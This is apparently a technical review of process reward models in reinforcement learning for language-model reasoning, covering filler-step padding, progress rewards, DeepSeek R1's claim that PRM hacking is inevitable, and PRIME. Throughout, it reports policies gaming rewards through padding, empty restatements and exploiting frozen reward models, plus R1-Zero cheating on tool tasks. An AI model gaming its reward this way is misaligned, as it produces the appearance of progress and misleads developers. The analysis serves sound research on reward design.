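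Delta also has a less obvious weakness. It rewards the last step only for the answer, so a step receives its own score only if another step follows. If the solution above stops at step 5 with a right answer, that step's return is 5. If the policy writes one more line, the return for step 5 rises to 5.93. The total doesn't change, because step 4's reward falls by the same 0.93, but the update for step 5 doesn't include that decrease. In principle, this slightly encourages the policy to delay ending the solution. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because step 5's clipped score is −0.02. This may be part of why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, although the differences are too small to be sure.

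Clip does not discourage all repetition, because a repeated line that scores above the threshold is neither rewarded nor penalized. Since only steps below the threshold are penalized, the policy can also lower its risk of a penalty by writing fewer steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) later found policies that shrank their solutions to a single long step, in a setup that penalized extra steps through the baseline.

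One simpler defence is a fixed penalty for each step, but it has to exceed the score of whatever the policy repeats. A penalty above 0.98 would stop the policy from copying its highest-scoring line, but it would also give every useful step a negative reward. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues give a slightly different formula, $r_k = s_k - kc_p$, in which the penalty grows with the step number. With an invented $c_p$ of 0.01, copies of a line that scores 0.98 keep adding reward until about the 98th step, when their total is roughly 47.5, more than the reward for nine right answers.

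Dividing the total score by the number of steps, called length normalization, works better than a length penalty. The total becomes an average, so adding 42 filler steps at 0.12 to the example lowers the average from 0.96 to 0.21. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues demonstrated the difference by padding a finished solution with lines such as "Step done", copies of a middle step, or copies of the final sentence. Under a length penalty, the padded solution earned a higher return than the original in all three cases, given enough repetition. Length normalization failed only when they repeated the final sentence, because its high score raised the average.

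That is rather weak evidence against normalizing by length. An average can't exceed 1, so padding could add at most about 0.04 in the example, compared with 5 for a right answer. They also tested these two defences only on edited solutions and didn't report full training runs with them.

None of these rules measures whether an extra step is useful. *Cliff* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which gives credit for the part of a solution before the first mistake. A model can lengthen that part with good reasoning or with padding, which is hacking, and only the judge's verdict on the text separates the two.

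### How much the repaired scores add

Clip and Delta together reached 31.44%, only 0.86 points above the answer reward alone, or 43 more correct answers on the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Chance could produce a difference of about that size between two such runs, though the expected variation is somewhat smaller because both were tested on the same problems. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars.

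They repeated the comparison on five other models. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher or lower accuracy was with Clip and Delta than with the answer reward alone.

| Policy | Start (greedy) | Answer reward (greedy) | With Clip and Delta (greedy) | Difference, greedy | Difference, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90% | 30.58% | 31.44% | +0.86 | +1.15 |
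| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98% | 70.26% | 70.94% | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00% | 76.34% | 76.78% | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54% | 60.14% | 60.54% | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30% | 76.42% | 76.00% | −0.42 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30% | 83.16% | 83.38% | +0.22 | +1.27 |

The average gain is about 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 with sampling. All six sampled results are positive, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. For comparison, with only the answer reward, increasing the attempts per question from one to eight raised the 1.5B model's greedy accuracy by 1.46 points.

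The process scores also did little to widen the range of problems the policies could solve. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right changed by between −0.18 and +0.44 points. The repaired scores seem to have made the policies somewhat more consistent on problems they could already solve.

The first clear case of PRM hacking had a simple fix, which counts against the strongest reading of "inevitable". But the results also gave developers little reason to use a PRM. Labeling its data, training it and running it all take compute, and the fixed version beat the answer reward by a margin that tuning the batch size could match.

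### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues' rephrasing policies are an example of gaming a single step. Their reward included the answer reward as well as the prover's chance of success, but they still learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In each of the four printed examples, the rest of the solution is one hurried run-on sentence, and one of the four gets the right answer. Training repeatedly got stuck in this pattern, although better solutions would have earned more reward.

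Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time from the question alone, and training rewards each step with the prover's chance of success after that step. Restating the question leaves the chance unchanged, so it earns 0.95. A useful first step might raise the chance to 0.97, and an ambitious one that goes wrong might lower it to 0.50. The useful step earns only 0.02 more than restating the question, and a policy that isn't yet good at the problem risks a much lower reward by trying. If training instead rewards the change in the prover's chance, the three steps earn 0, +0.02 and −0.45.

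In theory the choice shouldn't matter, because the chance before the step is the same for every possible next step, so subtracting it doesn't change which step is best. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards give identical updates if training includes every option at once. In practice training uses a few sampled steps and an imperfect baseline, so a large positive reward tends to reinforce whatever the policy happened to write. Subtracting the earlier chance removes most of that noise.

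This also bears on Delta, because Delta gives each step nearly the same kind of credit as the reward that failed: the step's own score plus the final result. The PRM behind that score learned from a larger model's ability to finish, which is close to a prover's chance of success. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues may have avoided the empty opening line because they gave a right answer five times the weight of a process score. (Delta also subtracts in the opposite direction from a progress reward, taking the later score away from the earlier one.)

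Setlur and colleagues credit a step with

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{after}) + \alpha\,\big[\,Q^{\mu}(\text{after}) - Q^{\mu}(\text{before})\,\big]$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of reaching the right answer, $Q^{\mu}$ is the prover's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The prover has to be a different model from the policy. If they were the same, the bracketed term would add no new information, because ordinary reinforcement learning already compares each step with what the policy would have achieved on average.

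The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong for the problem. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with a 30% chance. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best, which succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K$. With four attempts, the chances become 34% and 76%, so the gap between the steps roughly doubles. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap nearly disappears.

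Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized update with exact values. Up to a constant, the policy's improvement is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(A^{\mu})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]$$

where $A^{\mu}$ and $A^{\pi}$ are a step's progress as measured by the prover and by the policy. The first term is large when the prover separates the policy's possible steps clearly. The second becomes negative when the two disagree about which steps help. Neither term requires the prover to be better than the policy, and in their training runs a 2B prover worked best even for a 9B policy.

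Progress rewards descend from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A shaping reward has the form $\gamma\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$, where $\Phi$ is any measure of how promising a situation is and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Adding it never changes which policies are optimal. With $\gamma = 1$, a policy that returns to where it started earns nothing from shaping, because its gains and losses cancel. With $\gamma$ slightly below 1, shaping penalizes standing still. *SHAPE* (2026) uses this to discourage wordiness by adjusting the discount to the length of each reasoning segment.

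The guarantee doesn't cover Setlur and colleagues' method as they ran it. The guarantee requires training to credit each step with its own change and all later ones, but they credit each step only with its own. This lets partial progress count even in solutions that fail, which is the purpose of the method. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on progress differences, deliberately gives up the guarantee for the same reason and keeps only the condition that any successful attempt outscores any failed one.

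### The gains from progress rewards

Setlur and colleagues trained two policies from Google's Gemma family, with 2B and 9B parameters. They first fine-tuned each on MATH and on its own correct solutions. During reinforcement learning, a frozen 9B verifier predicted the prover's chance of success at each step. The team ran 10,000 updates on the smaller policy and 5,000 on the larger.

Accuracy rose by 11 points for the 2B policy and 15 for the 9B policy. Both finished more than 7 points above runs without the progress reward and matched those runs' accuracy in about a sixth of the updates. (Setlur and colleagues name the comparison run after outcome reward models, but its written objective uses the answer key.) Unlike Clip and Delta, the progress reward also helped the policy solve new problems. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts was right rose by more than 7 points at every $N$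 up to 128, and the 2B policy solved problems that the fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

This is much better than the 0.86 points from Clip and Delta, but the change in reward may not explain the whole difference. Setlur and colleagues' verifier was more than four times the size of their smaller policy, while Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues' PRM was the same size as the policy it trained. The policies and training algorithms also differed, and neither group tried the other's reward.

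The progress reward also left room for hacking. Setlur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for the 2B policy and 3 for the 9B one. At $\alpha = 5$, a wrong solution that raises the verifier's estimate from 0.2 to 0.9 collects 3.5 over its steps, compared with 1 for a right answer. Accuracy still held up, even though the policies soon overtook the provers that the verifier had learned from. This is evidence against the claim that a frozen PRM always breaks down in training. But the test was fairly gentle, because the learning rate was a tenth of what Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues used for their 1.5B models, and a limit of 512 tokens per solution left little space for padding.

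The claim of a sixfold saving also leaves out the compute needed to build the verifier. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues labelled over 300,000 partial solutions using 20 completions each, or about 6 million completions. The 2B training run used about 320,000 attempts in total, at 32 per update, so reaching the same accuracy six times sooner saved around 270,000. On these figures, the verifier would have to be used in many training runs before it saved as many attempts as the completions needed to build it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) raises the same objection to step-level rewards in general, because a reward that performs better per update can still perform worse per token. The objection is weaker against the higher final accuracy, which the runs without the progress reward never reached.

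## January 2025: DeepSeek's statement that hacking is inevitable

Three months after these results, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not use a PRM to teach it to reason. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains why in one paragraph, and researchers still cite a sentence from that paragraph as evidence that PRMs fail in reinforcement learning.

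### What DeepSeek wrote

The paragraph belongs to a list of unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek calls PRMs a reasonable way to guide a model and then names three limitations:

- Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- "[O]nce a model-based PRM is introduced, it inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the training pipeline.

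The text around the third point is more cautious. DeepSeek introduces the list by saying that its failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". It ends the paragraph by saying that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning a PRM's "advantages are limited compared to the additional computational overhead it introduces". This comparison implies that PRMs had some advantages and so did not ruin every run.

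DeepSeek also uses softer wording. In describing its reward, it writes that a neural reward model, whether outcome or process, "may suffer from reward hacking" at large scale. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that rewards assigned by a model become "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses". Both statements describe a risk that applies to learned rewards in general.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the revised work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The PRM paragraph, including the word "inevitably", was unchanged in the supplement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. The review adds little support for the claim about PRMs, because DeepSeek gave no PRM training results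 for the reviewers to check.

### The evidence behind the sentence

DeepSeek supports "inevitably" by citing Leo Gao and colleagues (2022). Their rise-and-fall curve is a good reason to expect trouble from any frozen learned reward, but they didn't train a PRM. As late as March 2026, *Reward Under Attack* described the weaknesses of PRMs as understudied compared with those of outcome-level reward models.

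The revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds DeepSeek's own example of reward hacking. A plot in the supplement shows reward rising over about 700 training steps while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. But the reward came from a model that judged how helpful a whole answer was, not from a PRM. Helpfulness is a poor proxy for correct code, whereas a PRM for mathematics is at least meant to measure correctness. The decline was also modest, with the plotted pass rate staying between about 28% and 36%.

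The same plot for a PRM, with a run on the answer reward alone as a control, would be better evidence. DeepSeek published neither, and it doesn't give the PRM's size, the source of its labels or the credit assignment rule. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), published a month later, includes a plot of this kind. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, process scores on validation data kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose during training, so comparing them didn't help detect the problem.

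The remaining evidence is DeepSeek's own account, which refers to "our experiments", so the company presumably did train policies with a PRM. The account deserves some weight because Peiyi Wang, the lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, was a core contributor to R1. DeepSeek credits Wang and Daya Guo with showing that outcome rewards alone produce long chains of reasoning. The company also had not disowned its earlier positive results. The January report cites *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* as evidence that reinforcement learning works, and its only criticism is that they depended on supervised data, which takes a long time to gather.

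Weak starting models could also explain the failure. DeepSeek dates its unsuccessful attempts to the early stages of the project. In its initial phase, the company applied reinforcement learning to a 7B model and a 16B one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Both models tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer, which could easily have looked like hacking. This explanation assumes that DeepSeek tested PRMs on the same models, but it doesn't specify which ones it used.

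### Long solutions make PRMs harder to use

The two less often quoted objections are more convincing, at least for models like R1, which often go back and revise their reasoning. In one printed solution, an intermediate version of R1-Zero (the first model in the project) squares both sides of an equation twice, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again. It isn't clear how a PRM should score a wrong step that the model catches two lines later. A PRM that judges correctness would penalize the step, and a rule that takes the lowest step score would give the whole solution a low score, although trying and rejecting ideas may be how the model solves hard problems. DeepSeek makes a similar point about the value networks used in PPO, arguing that a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward if the model may later contradict what it wrote.

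Long solutions are also expensive to label. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. Suppose that a step is 50 tokens long, which gives about 176 steps. With eight completions per step, as in *Math-Shepherd*, labelling one solution takes about 1,400 completions. On average each has half the solution left to write, so the total is roughly 6 million tokens. A 500-token solution would need about 20,000. The cost grows with the square of the length, because a longer solution has more steps and each completion is also longer. (A developer could label only some of the steps, at the price of a coarser signal.)

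The worry about automatic judging has weakened since, partly because R1, which DeepSeek introduced in the same report, proved unusually good at labelling steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted R1 to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. Its average F1 score was 83.5, compared with 78.3 for the best dedicated PRM they tested and 31.5 for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. R1 was still far from a safe source of reward. When strong reasoning models judged their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were right, and process scores would matter most on such problems.

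### Why the claim was persuasive

R1-Zero made the case against PRMs look stronger than the paragraph did. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, using GRPO and without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. The rewards came from fixed rules. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to give in a set format such as a box. For code, a compiler ran the solution against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, but no reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

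Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January report and to 77.9% in Guo and colleagues' version. The second result means the model went from solving about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Over the same run, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

DeepSeek estimates that the run took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek had chosen GRPO partly to avoid PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy. A PRM would have added another network, along with the work of labelling and retraining. A developer had little reason to add one when an answer key alone gave such a good result.

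That is a good argument against using PRMs where answers can be checked, but it has nothing to do with hacking. It also doesn't show that a PRM wouldn't have helped, because DeepSeek reports no version of R1-Zero trained with one.

The training settings suggest why DeepSeek might have expected hacking. For a 32B version of R1-Zero, the company used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps it also reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy, as *DeepSeekMath* did between rounds. Over more than 10,000 steps, a policy trained this way could move very far from the solutions that a frozen PRM had learned from. Training used about 5 million attempts, compared with roughly 9 million in *DeepSeekMath*. The looser constraint is therefore more likely than the amount of sampling to explain why the company's experience changed, although DeepSeek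 tested neither explanation.

Models trained without a PRM can also cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tool-use tasks that offer opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero exploited them 13.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, 0.6%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cautions that all of the training after the base model differs between the two, so rule-based rewards may not explain the entire gap. The exploits also occurred in new tasks, so they don't show that R1-Zero's rewards for mathematics were faulty.

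### From a remark to a finding

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, attributes the new prominence of rule-based rewards to R1's success, which seems right. Researchers have been less careful with the R1 report's paragraph on PRMs. In May 2025, Feng and colleagues credited the report with "demonstrating that PRMs did not yield significant gains" in complex reasoning, and listed a "systemic vulnerability to reward hacking" among PRMs' fundamental limitations. DeepSeek had published no numbers that could demonstrate either claim.

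By June 2026 the claim had appeared in study material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a practice question on why R1 doesn't use a PRM. The book's answer is partly that policies can learn to write steps that look correct to the PRM but aren't. This mechanism is plausible, and the filler steps of October 2024 are a cruder version of it, but DeepSeek never described such steps in its own runs. The book's answer also includes a better explanation, that PRMs are unnecessary for checkable tasks.

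### Which "inevitable" the report supports

The weakest reading, that every realistic PRM has an exploitable flaw, doesn't depend on DeepSeek's experiments. The report gives modest support to the second reading, that ordinary training will find the flaw if it runs long enough. Its support is an analogy with other reward models, a curve for helpfulness and the judgment of an experienced team. This should make a developer wary of a long run against a frozen PRM, especially with a weak KL penalty, but it doesn't show that such runs always fail.

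DeepSeek's practice counts against the strongest reading of its statement, that no practical measure prevents hacking. The company used a learned reward in the final training stage of R1 even though it knew policies could hack it. For tasks without a reliable reward, it limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. That stage also included reasoning problems. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during the stage, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. A hackable reward was evidently still useful in a short run, alongside rewards that were harder to hack.

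DeepSeek also says that using a language model to compare an answer with a known correct one is a robust defence against hacking, so it doesn't regard every model-based reward as bound to be hacked. Later in 2025, it returned to rewarding the quality of the reasoning itself in DeepSeekMath-V2.

In the sentence where DeepSeek calls hacking inevitable, it also mentions a remedy, retraining the reward model, and objects only to the effort involved. A fair restatement would be that in a long run with checkable answers, the policy will probably hack a frozen PRM, and that DeepSeek did not think a PRM was worth the effort of preventing this. That effort depends heavily on how the PRM is retrained. Labelling long solutions with sampled completions takes a great deal of compute, but a PRM that could learn from the answer rewards already computed during training would need no step labels.

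## From February 2025: retraining the reward model as the policy changes

DeepSeek objected to retraining a PRM because of the effort. Within weeks, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, published PRIME, a method that retrains the PRM on every batch of attempts and needs no step labels. They agree with DeepSeek that optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually leads to hacking, which they attribute to distribution shift, a growing mismatch between the solutions the PRM was trained on and the ones the policy now produces.

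A developer could label the policy's new solutions and keep training the PRM on them, but labelling each step takes a lot of computation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that collecting step labels by sampling completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on whole solutions. The developer would have to repeat the labelling at every update.

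### Step rewards from final answers

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels by using an ordinary language model as the PRM. They start with two copies of the same model, leave one unchanged as a reference ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and train the other ($\pi_\phi$). The reward for a token $y_t$, given the text $y_{<t}$ before it, is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

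where $\beta$ sets the scale (0.05 in their experiments). If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the trained copy gives it 0.6, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. If the trained copy gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.055.

The only labels are whether final answers were right. A solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, $r(y) = \beta \log \pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Training converts this score into a probability of being right and fits it to the label. Each right solution raises the trained copy's probability for its tokens, and each wrong one lowers it. These changes mostly cancel for tokens that are equally common in right and wrong solutions, so those tokens end up with little reward. In the fraction problem from the first section, right solutions continue "5x = 6x −"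 with 14 and many wrong ones continue it with 7. Credit should concentrate on that token, although no label marked it.

Yuan and colleagues also prove what the running total of these rewards means. Let $q_t$ be the sum for the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the reference model finishes the partial solution in every way it might. To see why, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This splits into a ratio for the text already written and a ratio for the continuation. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves the sum of $\pi_\phi$ over all continuations, which is 1. Only the first ratio remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

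So $q_t$ is a kind of average score for the solutions that could follow, and each token's reward is the change in that average. This reward is a progress reward like that of Setlur and colleagues, with the reference model as the prover. The average gives more weight to higher-scoring continuations. If half of the continuations score 0.1 and half score −0.1, $q_t$ is about 0.066 at $\beta = 0.05$, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.

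The result holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it does not show that $q_t$ tracks real progress. It ties the score of a partial solution to the PRM's own scores for the finished solutions that could follow. Whether $q_t$ tracks real progress depends entirely on how accurate those scores are.

### The PRIME training loop

PRIME starts with the policy, the PRM and the reference as copies of one model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each training step then works as follows:

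1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem (four in the main experiments).
2. A program checks the answers, and a filter drops some problems based on how often the attempts succeeded.
3. The PRM and the reference score every token.
4. The PRM trains on the same solutions, using the correctness of their final answers as labels.
5. The policy trains on an advantage with two parts, the answer reward and the sum of the token rewards from that point on. PRIME compares each part with the other attempts at the problem before adding them.

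In this version, the token rewards come from the PRM as it was before step 4. Updating the PRM first made it more accurate but hardly changed the policy's training rewards, so a delay of one batch seems harmless.

PRIME avoids the flaw that led to filler steps in October 2024, when every PRM score was positive and so each extra line added reward. In PRIME, both models assign a repeated line a probability close to 1, so the log ratio is close to zero and the line adds almost no reward before the comparison with other attempts.

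Hacking is still possible. Cui and colleagues describe their rewards as potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, this guarantee holds only if every finished solution has the same potential. PRIME's potential at the end is $r(y)$, the PRM's score for the whole solution, so a wrong solution that the PRM scores too highly still earns extra reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the April 2025 method PURE was motivated by the related worry that summing imperfect process scores compounds their errors.

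### What PRIME gained

Cui and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 230,000 worked examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after 240 steps. REINFORCE is the simplest of the four algorithms and here uses no baseline.

| Algorithm | Answer reward alone | With PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
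| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% | +4.1 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | +3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | +1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | +1.7 |

In a longer RLOO comparison of 800 steps, accuracy with PRIME kept growing and finished 3.7% ahead. That is decent evidence against early collapse, but the run was short compared with the more than 10,000 steps DeepSeek used to train its 32B version of R1-Zero.

One PRIME ablation suggests that much of the gain may not come from step-level credit. It used the same PRM only as a baseline, which makes the advantage of token $t$ the answer reward minus $q_{t-1}$. When the PRM supplies rewards instead, the token rewards from $t$ onward add up to $r(y) - q_{t-1}$. The two versions therefore differ only by $r(y)$, which is the same for every token in the solution. Average accuracy was 36.0% with REINFORCE and the answer reward alone, 36.6% with the PRM as baseline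 and 37.8% with the PRM as reward. About two-thirds of the improvement thus came from adding $r(y)$, a score for the whole solution. These are small differences between single runs, but PRIME may work partly by giving a more graded version of the answer reward.

To test whether updating matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate PRM in advance on 500,000 extra solutions from other models. They ran PRIME with this PRM frozen and with it updated, and measured how well each version told the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. The frozen PRM started out accurate and gradually got worse, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated PRM also did better. The best results came from a PRM that began as a copy of the policy's starting model and learned only from the policy's own attempts.

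This is direct evidence of distribution shift but weaker evidence of hacking, since a PRM can become less accurate without the policy exploiting its errors. The policy also received the answer reward in every run, which would have limited the damage from a bad PRM.

When the PRM was updated, its size made little difference. With a 7B policy, PRMs of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. In Leo Gao and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models, larger ones withstood optimization much better. Training on recent data may partly make up for a reward model's smaller size, although the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

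Results were less encouraging when training skipped the fine-tuning stage, as R1-Zero's did. Accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suspect this happened because the policy's responses had become less diverse. A run from the same base model with only the answer reward would help show whether the PRM contributed.

### Trained on whole solutions, used on partial ones

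Shiping Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training leaves PRIME's token rewards poorly determined. The labels constrain only the total reward for a finished solution, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the labels equally well. A PRM could credit the step that solved the problem or a formatting habit common in correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then uses the individual token rewards, which were never compared with labels during training.

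Their evidence comes from ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM of the kind PRIME uses had an F1 score of 42.2 when built on Qwen3-8B and 25.4 when built on Qwen3-0.6B. The test probably overstates the problem for training, because these PRMs learned from solutions with a fixed structure of labelled actions, and ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently. During reinforcement learning, the PRM mostly scores solutions in the format it was trained on.

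To fix this, Shiping Gao and colleagues propose training the PRM on every prefix of a solution (the text up to a given token), labeling each prefix with the solution's final outcome. They can use this label because the outcome is a noisy sample of the chance of success from each prefix. They divide the running total by the prefix's length, $\bar v_t = q_t/t$, and train the PRM to keep this average above a positive margin throughout correct solutions and below a negative margin throughout wrong ones. This changes only the training target, so the reward for a token is still the change in $q_t$.

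This raised the ProcessBench scores to 45.6 for Qwen3-8B and 39.1 for Qwen3-0.6B. The next table shows how it affected the policies' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Start | GRPO, answer reward alone | PRIME | GRPO with repaired PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
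| Llama3.2-3B | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME's advantage over the answer reward is much smaller here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments, and PRIME did worse than the answer reward on both Llama models. This comparison also uses a different algorithm from PRIME's usual RLOO. The repaired PRM did better than the answer reward on all four models, though by only 0.1 points on the larger Llama model.

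Even the repaired rewards are only weakly related to outcomes at the level of individual tokens. Shiping Gao and colleagues took 2,500 candidate next tokens, let the policy finish a solution from each, and found a correlation of 0.02 between the token's reward and the outcome. A low figure is unsurprising, because a single token rarely decides whether a long solution succeeds and one completion is a noisy measure. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rewards nudge the policy toward text the PRM scores highly and shouldn't be read as estimates of eventual success. How safe that nudge is depends on the PRM staying accurate.

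### Agents that act over many steps

The clearest case of hacking among these systems involved a frozen PRM for an agent, a language model that acts in an environment. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Sanjiban Choudhury trained a 3B Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, with up to 30 actions per task. In each round of Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, the current policy attempts many tasks, and the target score for an action is the average outcome of all attempts that took it in the same situation. A new PRM learns to predict these targets. The policy then trains on the PRM's scores, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the previous round's policy.

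This is the run mentioned earlier, in which process scores kept rising as success fell. The PRM was trained on 10,000 rollouts (recorded attempts). The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%. The extra PRMs that failed to reveal the problem were trained in the same way on the same policy's attempts, so they may have had the same blind spots.

Choudhury set out to test whether 70,000 rollouts would help, but reports only success rates for the larger set, 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. The 82% peak with less data is higher than 73.9%, so the figures probably come from different tasks or starting points. These success rates don't show whether more data prevents hacking.

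Retraining between rounds helped. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round it levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training data. A new PRM allowed further progress. The last gain was about three of the 134 test tasks, so it is unclear whether a fourth round would have added anything.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts PRIME's idea to agents in a method called iStar. iStar updates the PRM alongside the policy, training it on pairs of attempts at the same task in which one attempt is better than the other. It rewards each complete action, including the reasoning before it, by comparing the probability the PRM gives that action with the probability the previous policy gave it. It then computes one advantage from the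 step rewards and another from the task outcomes, and adds the two.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, iStar succeeded on 86.5% of tasks, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for RLOO using only the task outcome. PRIME learned quickly at first, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. Liu and colleagues think a reward for every token adds too much noise over long interactions. In a single-seed ablation, switching iStar from step rewards to token rewards lowered its success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%.

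iStar also passes the two-curve test over its 200 training steps on WebShop and on a visual puzzle game. Step rewards rose first and task rewards followed, while attempts became shorter, the opposite of padding. Liu and colleagues also tried it on open-ended social conversations, where a model judges whether a character reached its goal. They report improvements of up to 14% and 48% on hard scenarios, but these are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.

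Another option is to update a PRM that writes out its checks. In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha and colleagues train such a generative verifier together with the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that such verifiers can be noisy and inconsistent across domains. Generative verifiers also slow training, because they have to write a check of each solution, whereas PRIME's PRM only has to read it.

### Updating or labels?

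Updating the reward model may not be the only reason these systems are stable. Each update also brings new labels, and in PRIME and iStar the policy receives the same labels directly as an answer or task reward.

Simply updating the PRM as the policy changes can do harm. Shiping Gao and colleagues trained Llama3.2-1B with a frozen version of their repaired PRM and with several updated versions, keeping the answer reward in the policy's training. With plain updating, the PRM's accuracy soon fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than with the frozen PRM. The cause was unbalanced labels. On an easy problem nearly every attempt is right, so a PRM can fit most of the labels without learning to tell good solutions from bad ones.

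They fixed this in two ways. The first gives more weight to the rarer outcome. If seven of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has a weight of 1/8 and the wrong one 7/8, so the two groups count equally. The second adjusts for the problem's success rate, so that the PRM learns mainly from surprising results. Either was enough to stabilize training, and using both worked best. This is good evidence that updating the PRM adds something beyond the answer reward, but only when the labels are informative. PRIME's filter may have helped similarly by removing some of the problems where nearly all attempts had the same outcome.

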